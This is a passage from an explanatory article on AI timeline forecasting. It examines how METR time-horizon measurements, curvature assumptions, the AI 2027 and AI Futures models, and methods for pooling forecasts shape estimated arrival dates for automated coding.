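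| Change to the method | Effect on Claude Opus 4.6's horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Other curves relating task length to success | up to 35% shorter | up to 81 days |
| Private tasks only | 40% shorter | 97 days |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 36% shorter | 84 days |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% shorter | 20–31 days |

The first row reflects an odd feature of the standard method. When METR treated Claude Opus 4.6 as having succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this performance was strictly better. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve and move the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks.

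The second row depends on a handful of public tasks, mostly in machine-learning research. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on them far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR suspects that the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter. The noise correction in the third row is the least certain. METR estimated it by adding noise to the task lengths and extrapolating backwards, and could not rule out any effect from zero to a 60% reduction.

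Delays of one to three months are small next to the 18 months between the fastest and slowest windows, but they don't include the effect of a lower final horizon on the trend rate. Leaving out the public tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes but changes most other models' horizons by only 5–10%, so the estimated trend slows. Counting from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023, the doubling time rises from 138 to 153 days. Together, the slower rate and the lower level delay the date when the horizon reaches a working month by five and a half months, compared with a little over three from the lower level alone.

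METR also corrected a mistake in its code that month. A penalty term had made the fitted curves too flat, which lengthened the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and tended to shorten those of weak ones. The doubling times in the January table predate this correction, so they are slightly too short. Reducing the longest horizons by 20% removes a third of a doubling, or about 5% of the growth since GPT-4, which is not enough to change which window matters.

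Measurements of new models may not settle the trend rate soon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks the series, has included a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

### Leaving out part of the data

A leave-one-out test refits the trend once for each observation, leaving that observation out. It shows whether a rate depends on a single model. The four record-setting models of 2025 are too few for a serious forecast, but they show how the test works.

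| Model left out | Doubling time | Horizon of a working month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | June 2027 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 158 days | January 2028 |
| o3 | 111 days | May 2027 |
| GPT-5 | 124 days | July 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95 days | January 2027 |

Removing a model from the middle moves the date by about a month, while removing one from either end moves it by five to seven months. A point affects the slope more the farther it is from the centre of the data and from the line. The newest model is always at one end, which helps explain why a trend can change noticeably with each release. Here, removing the newest model makes the trend faster, because the record rose more slowly between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 than it had earlier in the year.

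In its March note, METR used the same idea to test how well its curves predict results. It removed one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each model's curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. The most accurate version assumed that every model's success rate falls equally steeply as tasks get longer, so estimating a separate steepness for each model seems to add mostly noise. That version gives Claude Opus 4.6 a shorter 50% horizon than the standard method.

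Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, ran a fuller set of perturbation tests on a different trend. They measured how well AI systems design experiments and interpret the results, using eight machine-learning research tasks and 24 human experts. Their main measure is a compute multiplier, which is 2x for a model that matches the best expert's score with half as much computation. They fitted separate lines before and after every possible date for a change in the trend, and kept the date that improved the fit most. The multiplier doubled every 14 months up to December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

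The faster rate held in all of their tests. The median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months when they changed the human reference, the way they compared models of very different ability and the form of the trend line, among other things. Dropping the two newest models gave a doubling time of 3.0 months. In that test, the break in the trend appeared in 82% of the resampled datasets, compared with at least 91% in every other test.

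But the choice of measure mattered far more than any of these changes. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the same runs by the quality of the final result, regardless of how much computation it took. That score doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period and showed no significant break. Forecasters have a reason to prefer the compute multiplier for predicting how much faster research will go, because it measures savings in a scarce input, but they should use the quality score to predict how good the results will be.

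When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Kokotajlo's estimate in the AI Futures Model with their faster rate, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues and that AI improves at the same pace on small, easily scored tasks as on research at the leading companies.

### Dividing a revision among its inputs

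When a forecaster changes several inputs at once, the effect of each on the date has to be separated out. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its estimates of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo's median fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

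A plain exponential is enough to show how to divide such a change. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours, a round figure within the range that METR's alternative curves allow for Claude Opus 4.6. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the old target is 6,000 hours and the new one 2,000:

before: 5.5 × log₂(6,000 / 1.5) = 5.5 × 11.97 = 65.8 months

after: 4 × log₂(2,000 / 1.5) = 4 × 10.38 = 41.5 months

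Shortening the doubling time and lowering the target together shorten the forecast by about 24 months, in either order. If the doubling time changes first, it saves 1.5 months on each of 11.97 doublings, or 18 months, and the lower target then saves another 6. If the target changes first, it removes 1.58 doublings of 5.5 months each, or almost 9 months, and the shorter doubling time then saves 16 months over the remaining 10.38 doublings.

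| Input | Changed first | Changed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 18 months | 16 months | 17 months |
| Required horizon | 9 months | 6 months | 7.5 months |

The two orders differ by 1.5 × 1.58 = 2.4 months, which is the interaction between the inputs. This difference arises only because both inputs changed, so there is no reason to assign more of it to either one. Averaging over the orders gives half to each, and the shares add up to the whole revision. With more inputs, the same averaging produces Shapley effects. A forecaster who reports only one order should at least say which, since the input that comes first gets all of the interaction.

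This calculation is simpler than the authors' model. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about 18 months, and his full model allows each doubling to be faster than the last. Lifland's median moved about as far, from early 2032 to mid-2030, although he shortened his doubling time by only one month and the update mentions no change to his target. The forecasters had also added newly tested models and switched to METR's new task set.

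One piece of evidence can affect several inputs, so dividing a revision among inputs does not show how much each piece of evidence contributed. Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon supported Kokotajlo's change to a faster rate, and its general performance persuaded him to lower the target. Part of the change in the rate came from METR's new tasks rather than from new AI systems. The old estimate of 5.5 months is about 167 days, close to the 165 days that METR's earlier tasks gave for the period since 2023. The new tasks gave 131 days, between Kokotajlo's revised figure of 122 days and Lifland's of 137.

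## Curvature: when each doubling is faster than the last

The formulas so far assume that every doubling takes the same time. In a superexponential trend, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in a subexponential trend it takes more. This curvature is also an input, and a forecaster who extends a plain exponential has set it to zero. Small changes in curvature can shift the forecast date more than large changes in either anchor.

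### The formula and its limit

Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction g less time than the one before. The doublings then last D, D(1 − g), D(1 − g)² and so on. Adding up the first N terms of this geometric series gives the time to arrival:

T = D × (1 − (1 − g)^N) / g

N is the number of doublings from start to target. As N grows, (1 − g)^N shrinks towards zero, so T never exceeds D/g. If the first doubling takes five months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, the trend reaches any target within 50 months. A negative g describes a subexponential trend, which has no such limit.

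| Doublings to the target | Growth required | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64-fold | 23 months | 30 months | 39 months |
| 12 | 4,096-fold | 36 months | 60 months | 107 months |
| 24 | 17 million-fold | 46 months | 120 months | 442 months |
| 48 | 280 trillion-fold | 50 months | 240 months | 400 years |

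Solving the same equation for the level after t months gives

level = start × (1 − g × t / D)^(−k), where k = −ln 2 / ln(1 − g)

For g = 0.1, k is about 6.6. The bracket falls to zero at t = D/g, and the level becomes infinite. After that date the bracket is negative and the formula has no real value.

Doubling the target now adds D(1 − g)^N to the wait instead of D, which is 1.4 months after 12 doublings and 12 days after 24. The starting value also affects the wait only through N, so if D stays fixed, an error in the starting value matters just as little. Going from 12 doublings to 24 multiplies the target by 4,096 but adds only ten months, while changing g from 0.1 to 0.05 with 24 doublings to go adds 25 months. Curvature can therefore make both anchors almost irrelevant, so that the date depends mainly on D and g.

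### The curve in the AI 2027 model

The timelines model that the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 used this formula. It forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80% success, starting from 15 minutes with a median first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters assigned 45% probability to a superexponential trend with g = 0.1, 10% to a subexponential trend, and most of the rest to an exponential one.

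In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code, with this curve as one of its main targets. With D = 4.5 and g = 0.1 the limit is 45 months, so the curve becomes infinite around the start of 2029 even before the model adds any speed-up from AI doing research. As titotal pointed out, a forecaster could start from a horizon of one nanosecond, require a horizon of a trillion years, and still forecast a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. That increase takes about 93 doublings, which by the formula are complete about two hours before the 45 months end.

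A Reddit user had already run a similar test on the full simulation, lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035. The change barely affected the runs with a superexponential trend. The exponential runs needed almost 36 extra doublings, at several months each, which moved the median later.

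The target horizon also mattered little on the superexponential trend. Lifland set it at ten years of work and his co-forecaster at a month and a half, an 80-fold difference. At their shared median doubling time, the two targets are 28 months apart on an exponential trend but less than eight months apart on the superexponential one.

The result depended heavily on g, so titotal was surprised that the original model fixed it at 10% in every superexponential run. A revised version in May 2025 replaced this with a range.

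titotal also objected to what the curve implies about AI development near the limit. With the model's median inputs, the horizon grows from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks. The model accounts separately for AI speeding up research, so this jump must come from five weeks of ordinary progress. A company's computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time, and titotal saw no reason for reliability on the longer tasks to rise so suddenly. The separate speed-up also makes the model's "exponential" option bend upwards in calendar time, so the superexponential option bends upwards for two reasons.

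### The fit to past data, and a bug

A trend meant to describe how AI improves should also roughly match its past improvement. To test this, titotal ran the model backwards from 2025 (backcasting) and compared the result with METR's measurements. The superexponential curve fitted them poorly, and the exponential curve fitted better, though not especially well.

The backward run also gave strange values for the speed-up of AI research. In 2022 the multiplier was about 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing researchers down, but the forecasters believed chatbots had slightly sped up progress.

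In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters traced most of this to a bug. The model set the research multiplier at about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the arrival of a superhuman coder, and filled in the values between them. The code interpolated the logarithm of the multiplier. Lifland had meant it to interpolate the logarithm of the multiplier minus one, for the same reason that the uplift formula extrapolates (uplift − 1). Halfway to the target the two methods give

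as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The bug therefore made research far too fast in the middle of the forecast. It also let the multiplier fall below 1 going backwards in time, which stretched out the past. In the intended version, the multiplier can fall only from 1.1 to 1.

Fixing the bug delayed the median arrival of a superhuman coder by about nine months. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for the corrections. Those corrections, together with fixes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the project's own, moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

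None of this changed g. The repaired superexponential curve fitted METR's data much better than before, and the exponential curve fitted the earliest models worse. The forecasters admit that the good fit was partly luck, since they had not tried running the model backwards before publishing it. The fit is also weaker support than it looks, because the exponential option extended a recent, faster doubling time into years when the doubling time was longer, so it was always going to miss the early data.

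A chart on the *AI 2027* website caused more confusion because its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling, while the model used 10%. The forecasters had meant the curve as a simplified illustration rather than model output, with the higher figure standing in roughly for the effect of AI on research. They later found that the code behind it was also wrong, since it made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier. At a doubling time of 4.5 months, changing the reduction from 10% to 15% moves the limit from 45 months to 30, so a reader who took the caption's figure for the model's would have badly misjudged the forecast. The project has apologised for the chart but thinks that titotal exaggerates its importance.

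### What a lower starting value ought to do

In response to the nanosecond example, the forecasters agree that the singularity date depends only on D and g, but they think anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also raise the doubling time. In their view, the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI systems already are. A system with a much shorter horizon would be on an earlier, slower part of the same curve, so the whole curve should move to the right.

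This makes a very large difference. If AI were weaker by k doublings, it would first have to climb back to today's level, and the extra wait would be

delay = D × ((1 − g)^(−k) − 1) / g

The project's illustration starts from a five-month doubling time and lowers the horizon from 15 minutes to one millisecond, a difference of almost 20 doublings. The doubling time at one millisecond would then be 40 months, and arrival would move back by 29 years.

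A superexponential trend makes the target matter less, but whether it makes the starting value matter less depends on why that value changed. If METR discovered that all its horizons were twice as long as they should be, the doubling time observed today would stay the same and only N would change, so the forecast would hardly move. This supports the project's claim, in reply to another of titotal's complaints, that putting uncertainty on the 15 minutes would have made little difference. But if AI systems really were half as capable as they are, the climb back to today's level would take D/(1 − g), or 5.6 months in this example, which is longer than the five months an exponential trend would add.

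### Why time horizons might have to bend upwards

titotal thought the original write-up offered little reason to prefer this curve. The forecasters accept that their reasoning was underdeveloped, and they withdrew one argument, which they say was in a footnote. But on reflection they would give superexponential growth more than the original 45%.

Their main argument starts from the definition of a time horizon. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. If an AI system eventually does better than people at coding tasks of every length, no task is long enough to push its success rate below 80%, so its 80% horizon is infinite. If AI reaches that level after a finite amount of progress, the trend must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Kwa and colleagues had already made the same argument.

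On the human-relative definition, an infinite horizon only requires an AI to manage whatever people can manage, which is much easier than solving every possible problem. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog objected that even a godlike superintelligence is a finite system, so its horizon might grow from ten years to 10,000 but would always be finite. This would be right if the horizon measured a task's intrinsic difficulty, such as its number of steps.

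Whether it would do so reliably enough is less certain. The forecasters consider three shapes for the success rate of such a system. It might rise with the length of the task, or fall but level off above 80%, or drop below 80% only for extremely long tasks, which would leave the horizon enormous but finite. They think an infinite horizon is substantially more likely, partly because of a thought experiment about human coders sped up 100 times. If such a coder could make 100 independent attempts at a task and recognise a success, the chance of succeeding at least once would be

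1 − (1 − p)^100

where p is the chance on a single attempt. This exceeds 80% once p is above roughly 1.6%. The assumption that attempts are independent is doing a lot of the work here. If a person fails at a ten-year project because of a wrong idea at the beginning, 99 more attempts based on the same idea will not help.

Even if the horizon does become infinite, that does not show when the trend begins to bend. It could stay almost exponential for years and then turn sharply upwards. The forecasters acknowledge this possibility, but their best guess is a more gradual change. Kokotajlo adds that a forecaster who expects a sudden jump at an unknown date should still have the probability that it has already happened rise smoothly over time.

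Their second argument is meant to show why the bend would be gradual. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take planning, breaking a project into parts, and noticing mistakes. These skills apply throughout a long project and across projects, so improving them should help with many long tasks at once. Redwood Research also expects successive doublings to get easier, and expects this sooner on software tasks whose results are easy to check, because an AI system can more readily spot its own mistakes and recover from them.

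titotal drew the opposite conclusion from how AI systems learn. Short tasks have plenty of tutorials and worked examples to train on. Year-long ones have far fewer, and people usually need years of experience to do them well. Both stories are plausible, and neither gives a number for g.

Lifland tried to get a value for g from his own intuition. He estimated how hard different jumps in horizon would be before working out what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks implied a g of about 0.07. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied about 0.3. With a five-month doubling time, the first figure gives a limit of 71 months and the second a limit of 17. His answers therefore don't fit a constant g, because they describe a trend that is close to exponential now and bends strongly once horizons reach weeks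 or months. He looked for a function that would match this better but found none that was comparably simple, so the project kept the old one.

### The doubling difficulty growth factor

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 calls this input the doubling difficulty growth factor, d, which equals 1 − g. A value of 1 means exponential growth, and lower values mean superexponential growth. The project's median was 0.92, compared with 0.9 in the superexponential runs of the earlier model.

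The factor d now applies to effective compute instead of directly to time. If the next doubling of the horizon needs τ orders of magnitude of effective compute, the one after it needs dτ, then d²τ, and so on. Adding these up to the target horizon gives the effective compute required for Automated Coder. This total never exceeds 12.5τ when d is 0.92, but grows without limit as the target rises when d is 1.

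In his note for METR, Kwa found that changing this input could delay Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He got the later date with a factor of 1, but others who used the same value got earlier dates. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, Kokotajlo gave 2034, five years later than his usual result, with his other inputs unchanged. In a later comment, he gave 2035. Another user, who mentioned no other change to the model, got 2042.

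The main reason for the disagreement is probably the target. In December 2025 Lifland required an 80% horizon of about 125 years of work, while Kokotajlo required three years. The table shows how much this difference matters under the simple formula, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes in November 2025 and using Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5.5 months.

| Growth factor d | Months to a 3-year horizon | Months to a 125-year horizon | Difference |
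|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 42 | 48 | 6 |
| 0.92 | 47 | 55 | 8 |
| 0.96 | 59 | 74 | 15 |
| 1.00 | 75 | 105 | 30 |
| 1.04 | 98 | 153 | 55 |

At a factor of 0.92, the two targets give October 2029 and June 2030, close to the full model's medians of 2029 for Kokotajlo and late 2030 for Lifland. Because each doubling is faster than the last, the two forecasters can disagree 40-fold about the target and still be only about a year apart on the date. Setting the factor to 1 removes this curvature and moves their dates further apart. The effect of the growth factor therefore depends on the target (an interaction), so no single figure for "the effect of curvature" can be right for both forecasters.

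However, the formula does not give a date as late as 2049. Even the 125-year target arrives in 2034 if the doubling time stays at 5.5 months. The rest of the delay comes largely from slower growth in computing power. Kwa's approximation of the project's projections has computing power growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold in 2030, with growth falling gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. If computing power were the only source of progress, one more order of magnitude would take 2.4 years at the first rate, 3.3 years at the second and more than ten at the last. A higher growth factor raises the effective compute required, and the extra compute has to be added in the years when effective compute grows most slowly.

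The present doubling time also matters. Kokotajlo found that with a doubling time of four months, closer to the recent trend, even purely exponential horizon growth put Automated Coder in 2030 rather than 2034. He also doubted whether he should hold his other inputs fixed. Someone who believes that horizons will only grow exponentially must mean something different by a three-year horizon, and might need to choose a different target.

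A member of the project compared the effects of these inputs in the full model. Raising the growth factor to 0.99, with the other inputs at their defaults, delayed Automated Coder to January 2040. Lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months produced the same delay. Raising the required horizon could not, even at the maximum the website allows. With the horizon at that maximum, the growth factor still had to rise to 0.95 to move the date to July 2038.

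The earlier model was less sensitive to curvature. With every other input at its median, it gave January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028 for exponential growth, a gap of only 20 months. It assumed that AI would speed up research much more before the milestone, which shortened the exponential path too. Correcting that assumption made the forecast more cautious, but probably also more dependent on the growth factor.

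### Why past data say so little about it

The growth factor can move a forecast date by two decades, but it is a change in a rate, which is harder to measure than the rate itself. Over the 2.4 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a factor of 0.92 would have shortened the doubling time by only 18%, whereas halving the last measurement changes the estimated doubling time by 71%.

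The signal should be clearer over a longer period. A factor of 0.92 per doubling would have shortened the doubling time by 42% over the 6.5 doublings since GPT-4. The doubling time has become much shorter, but a single acceleration in 2024 would produce similar data. Kokotajlo leaned towards that explanation in December 2025, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up at about the same time and he had no theoretical reason to expect those trends to be superexponential. He also expected progress to slow again once companies could no longer expand the training of reasoning models so quickly.

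The oldest measurements could help distinguish a steady bend in the trend from a sudden break, but they are the least trustworthy. METR had to test models older than GPT-3.5 on a different kind of task, and the AI Futures Project gives these models much less weight. Lifland thinks GPT-3's 80% horizon should be essentially zero rather than two seconds. titotal objected to leaving these models off a chart, because including them made the project's curve look worse.

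Dates also reflect the combined effect of everything that drives progress. If horizons doubled faster in 2025 than in 2023, each doubling may have needed less effective compute, effective compute may have grown faster, or AI may have begun to help with research. The growth factor describes only the first of these. To isolate it, a forecaster has to estimate past effective compute, which is uncertain too.

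titotal showed how freely the data allow different curves. One was the project's own formula, refitted to METR's measurements with a g of 8.4%. The other was an alternative with the same number of adjustable inputs, in which growth also speeds up but never becomes infinite. Both passed close to all the measurements. By 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agreed with this part of the critique and said they liked it. In their view, METR's data are weak evidence both for superexponential growth and against it, so they rely on the conceptual arguments instead.

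Those arguments mostly concern horizons longer than anyone has measured. METR can reliably measure horizons only up to 16 hours, one and a third doublings short of even a 40-hour week, and Lifland does not expect much of a bend before horizons reach weeks. If he is right, a good exponential fit up to that point would not be evidence against superexponential growth later. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that the expense of building and timing longer tasks might force METR to stop measuring horizons by 2027, leaving forecasters unable to tell a steady exponential from the start of a rise to infinity.

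Kwa concludes that time horizon is too poorly defined to settle this input, and would rather forecast from measures closer to the work itself, such as uplift.

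## Weights: combining several anchoring methods

Combining several anchoring methods means taking a weighted sum of their probabilities of arrival by each date t, or in compact notation

F(t) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(t)

This weighted mixture suits a forecaster who thinks one of the methods is roughly right but does not know which. Each method's weight is then the probability that that method is the right one.

Moving an amount of weight Δ from method 2 to method 1 changes the forecast by

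ΔF(t) = Δ × (F₁(t) − F₂(t))

Suppose method 1 gives an 80% probability of arrival by 2030 and method 2 gives 30%. Moving 10 points of weight changes the forecast by 0.1 × 50 = 5 points. If a forecaster instead raises the weight of method i and shrinks all the others in proportion, the change is

ΔF(t) = Δ × (Fᵢ(t) − F(t)) / (1 − wᵢ)

Setting Δ = −wᵢ gives the effect of dropping the method, which is a quick test of how much the forecast depends on it.

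The weights affect the forecast only where the methods give different probabilities, and the effect can be large there. No choice of weights can move the forecast above the highest of those probabilities or below the lowest, so reweighting will not help much if every method is too slow.

### Why the median can jump

As weight moves from one method to another, the probability of arrival by a fixed date changes linearly, but the median arrival time does not. Suppose a fast method gives a normal distribution for arrival time with a mean of 3 years and a standard deviation of 1 year, and a slow method gives one with a mean of 11 years and a standard deviation of 3 years.

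| Weight on the fast method | Probability of arrival within 4 years | Median of the mixture | Weighted average of the two medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 3.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 60% | 51% | 3.9 years | 6.2 years |
| 50% | 43% | 5.0 years | 7.0 years |
| 40% | 34% | 8.1 years | 7.8 years |
| 20% | 18% | 10.0 years | 9.4 years |

Reducing the fast method's weight from 60% to 40% delays the median by more than four years, while the average of the two medians moves by only 1.6 years. For a median m, the change per unit of weight moved to method 1 is

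dm/dw₁ = −(F₁(m) − F₂(m)) / f(m)

where f(m) is the mixture's probability density at the median. When the median falls in the gap between two methods, the top of this fraction is close to 1 and the bottom is close to zero. At equal weights, one point of weight moves the median in the example by about three months. At 80% on the fast method, it moves the median by about a week. If each method gave a single exact date, the median would jump from one date to the other as the weight passed 50%.

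Two people who use the same methods and almost the same weights can therefore publish medians several years apart. Comparing their probabilities for a fixed date would show that they disagree only slightly.

### Three ways to pool

The weighted mixture, or linear pool, averages probabilities. A logarithmic pool instead multiplies the densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the product so that it sums to one:

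f(t) ∝ f₁(t)^w₁ × f₂(t)^w₂

Quantile averaging averages dates. For each probability p, it takes the dates t₁(p) and t₂(p) at which the methods reach that probability, and sets

t(p) = w₁t₁(p) + w₂t₂(p)

With equal weights on the same fast and slow methods, the three rules give very different forecasts.

| Rule | Median | 10th to 90th percentile | Probability of arrival within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
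| Linear pool | 5.0 years | 2.2 to 13.5 years | 43% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.8 years | 2.1 to 5.5 years | 56% |
| Quantile averaging | 7.0 years | 4.4 to 9.6 years | 7% |

In a logarithmic pool, any method can nearly rule out a date by giving it almost no probability. The fast method has the narrower distribution, so it nearly rules out more dates and dominates the result despite its equal weight. Quantile averaging puts the most likely date at seven years, although the fast method gives almost all its probability to earlier dates. The linear pool keeps the dates favored by each method plausible, but its range is wide.

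*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) proves that the two averages have the same mean but that averaging quantiles always gives the narrower forecast. Averaging quantiles also did better on professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. Those economists mostly share a view of how the economy works and differ over the numbers, so a compromise makes sense. When two methods rest on rival accounts of what drives progress, a date halfway between their forecasts may be one that neither account supports. Averaging probabilities (the linear pool), as the AI Futures Project does, is then the safer choice.

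### Estimated weights and equal weights

Research on economic forecasting has repeatedly found that weights estimated from past accuracy do no better than equal weights, or do worse, even though it seems obvious that the more accurate method should get more weight. Stock and Watson (2004) named this result the forecast combination puzzle in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They forecast economic growth in seven countries, using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and, on average, less accurate than a simple benchmark that used only past growth. Combined forecasts often beat that benchmark, and the most successful combinations, such as the plain mean, responded least to how well each predictor had done recently.

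Much of the explanation is that the best weights are hard to estimate and not worth much. For two unbiased forecasts with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ between their errors, the weight on the first that minimises the variance of the combined error is

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If the second forecast's typical error is 20% larger than the first's and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight on the first is 68%. Using 50% instead raises the variance of the combined error by only about 4%, because the increase grows with the square of the distance from the best weight. Estimating the weight from n past forecasts also raises the variance, by roughly 1/n. In this example, estimated weights are better than equal ones only after about 22 past forecasts, because with fewer, the estimation error outweighs the information in the track record.

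In *Comparing Trained and Untrained Probabilistic Ensemble Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths in the United States*, Ray, Brooks, Bien and colleagues (2023) studied how to combine forecasts from many research teams. The teams' relative accuracy changed over time, and some forecasts were occasionally very wrong. An equally weighted median of the teams' forecasts was a good choice in those conditions, although weighting by past performance could help when some teams had been reliably good.

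Forecasts of Automated Coder have no such track record because the milestone has not yet been reached. Any argument for unequal weights therefore has to be about the methods themselves.

### The three methods of August 2026

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model set the effective compute required for Automated Coder from time horizon alone, which amounts to a weight of 1 on that method. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project also gave some weight to revenue, but only in its forecasters' overall views, outside the model. In August 2026, the forecasters added revenue and uplift to the model.

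The time-horizon method still adds up the effective compute that each doubling needs until the horizon reaches its target.

For revenue, the model uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks, which it treats as rising by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. The forecasters fit an exponential curve from ECI to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer and guess the revenue at which Automated Coder would have just arrived. If each tenfold rise in revenue takes k points of ECI, then

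required ECI = current ECI + k × log₁₀(revenue at arrival / revenue today)

So far k has been about 15. The index is rising by about 15 points a year, which fits the tenfold annual growth in Anthropic's revenue. The forecasters expect that growth to slow soon and put the current rate at five- to sevenfold a year, which raises k to between 18 and 21. If, for illustration, Automated Coder needed a hundredfold increase in revenue, it would take 2.4 to 2.9 years at the current rate, instead of 2 years at tenfold growth.

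Tying revenue to capability has an advantage over extending a line through time, because the revenue forecast adjusts if capability changes, for example when data-centre construction slows down or AI begins to speed up research. But a company's revenue also depends on its profit margins and on how much of its computing power it uses to serve customers. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post also pointed out that much AI revenue in 2026 came from corporate pilot projects and from computing deals that suppliers had financed, so it could keep rising while capability stood still. Another noted that close competition could hold revenue down even as capability rose.

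The uplift method works differently because the model already predicts uplift. One of its components combines human programmers and AI agents into a total amount of coding labour at each level of capability. Fitting this component means settling three things:

- how much uplift AI provides today
- how the difficulty of coding tasks is spread out, and in particular whether a long tail of hard tasks resists automation after AI can do most of the rest
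- the capability level at which AI can do all of the tasks and so counts as Automated Coder

The other two methods use the trend in time horizon or revenue to determine the capability level for Automated Coder. In the uplift method, the forecaster supplies the current doubling time of (uplift − 1). Once the component matches today's uplift and its rate of increase, the forecaster can use the model to find the level required for Automated Coder.

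The AI Futures Project forecasters give uplift the most weight because it has a clearer target and because they expect (uplift − 1) to grow more nearly exponentially than time horizon as effective compute increases, which makes the result less dependent on curvature. They concede that time horizon is easier to measure than uplift. Revenue is also easy to measure, but it is a much less direct sign of coding ability. These arguments for favouring uplift are reasonable, but they don't imply any particular weight.

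According to a commenter quoting the model's website, Kokotajlo's uplift method has a mixture weight of 49.9% and a median of October 2027, with 10th and 90th percentiles of November 2026 and May 2031. That median is seven months earlier than the three-input uplift formula's date of May 2028, because in the full model (uplift − 1) doubles faster as Automated Coder approaches.

### Three forecasters, three dates

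The forecasters chose their own inputs and weights, and each then adjusted the model's result by judgement. Lifland and colleagues published these overall forecasts for Automated Coder, which assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Main adjustments to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | One month earlier and slightly narrower |
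| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | Less probability by 2030 and by 2035 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | Later, for unknown errors and shortages of data |

The forecasters' medians are 26 months apart, but Kokotajlo said he got basically the same answer from all three methods. For anyone using these forecasts, which forecaster to believe therefore matters more than how to weight the methods.

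One reader found the gap odd and wondered why anyone else should change their mind if Lifland and Kokotajlo could not persuade each other. Another replied that it was interesting that people with similar information could reach such different dates. An equal-weight linear pool of the three forecasts would have a median near the end of 2028, estimated by interpolating between their published percentiles. But that median would not show the most useful information in the table, which is that the forecasters nearly agree on the chance of very early arrival and differ by four decades at the 90th percentile.

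### What agreement among the methods is worth

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods independently gave nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and he took the agreement as some reason to be more confident. His co-authors also found it somewhat encouraging.

Because the methods agree, the weights matter little for his median. He moved the model's result one month earlier to get November 2027, so the model's median was presumably about December. Judging from its percentiles, the uplift method gives a probability of about 55% by then. It has half the weight, so the other two methods must average about 45% for the combined probability to be 50%. Equal weights would shift 17 percentage points of weight from uplift to the other two methods. This would lower the combined probability by 0.17 × 10, or less than two points, and move the median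 by less than a month.

This calculation applies only near the median. Methods with the same median can have very different late tails, and a time-horizon forecast probably has a long one, because some of its runs combine nearly exponential growth with a very demanding target. The weights could therefore affect the 90th percentile considerably.

Whether agreement should also increase confidence in the date is harder to say. The mixture formula gives no such increase, because a mixture of three identical distributions is just the same distribution. Kokotajlo therefore had to narrow his forecast by hand. The size of a justified narrowing depends on how far the methods' errors are independent. If each has an error with standard deviation s and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of the three has a standard deviation of

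s × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

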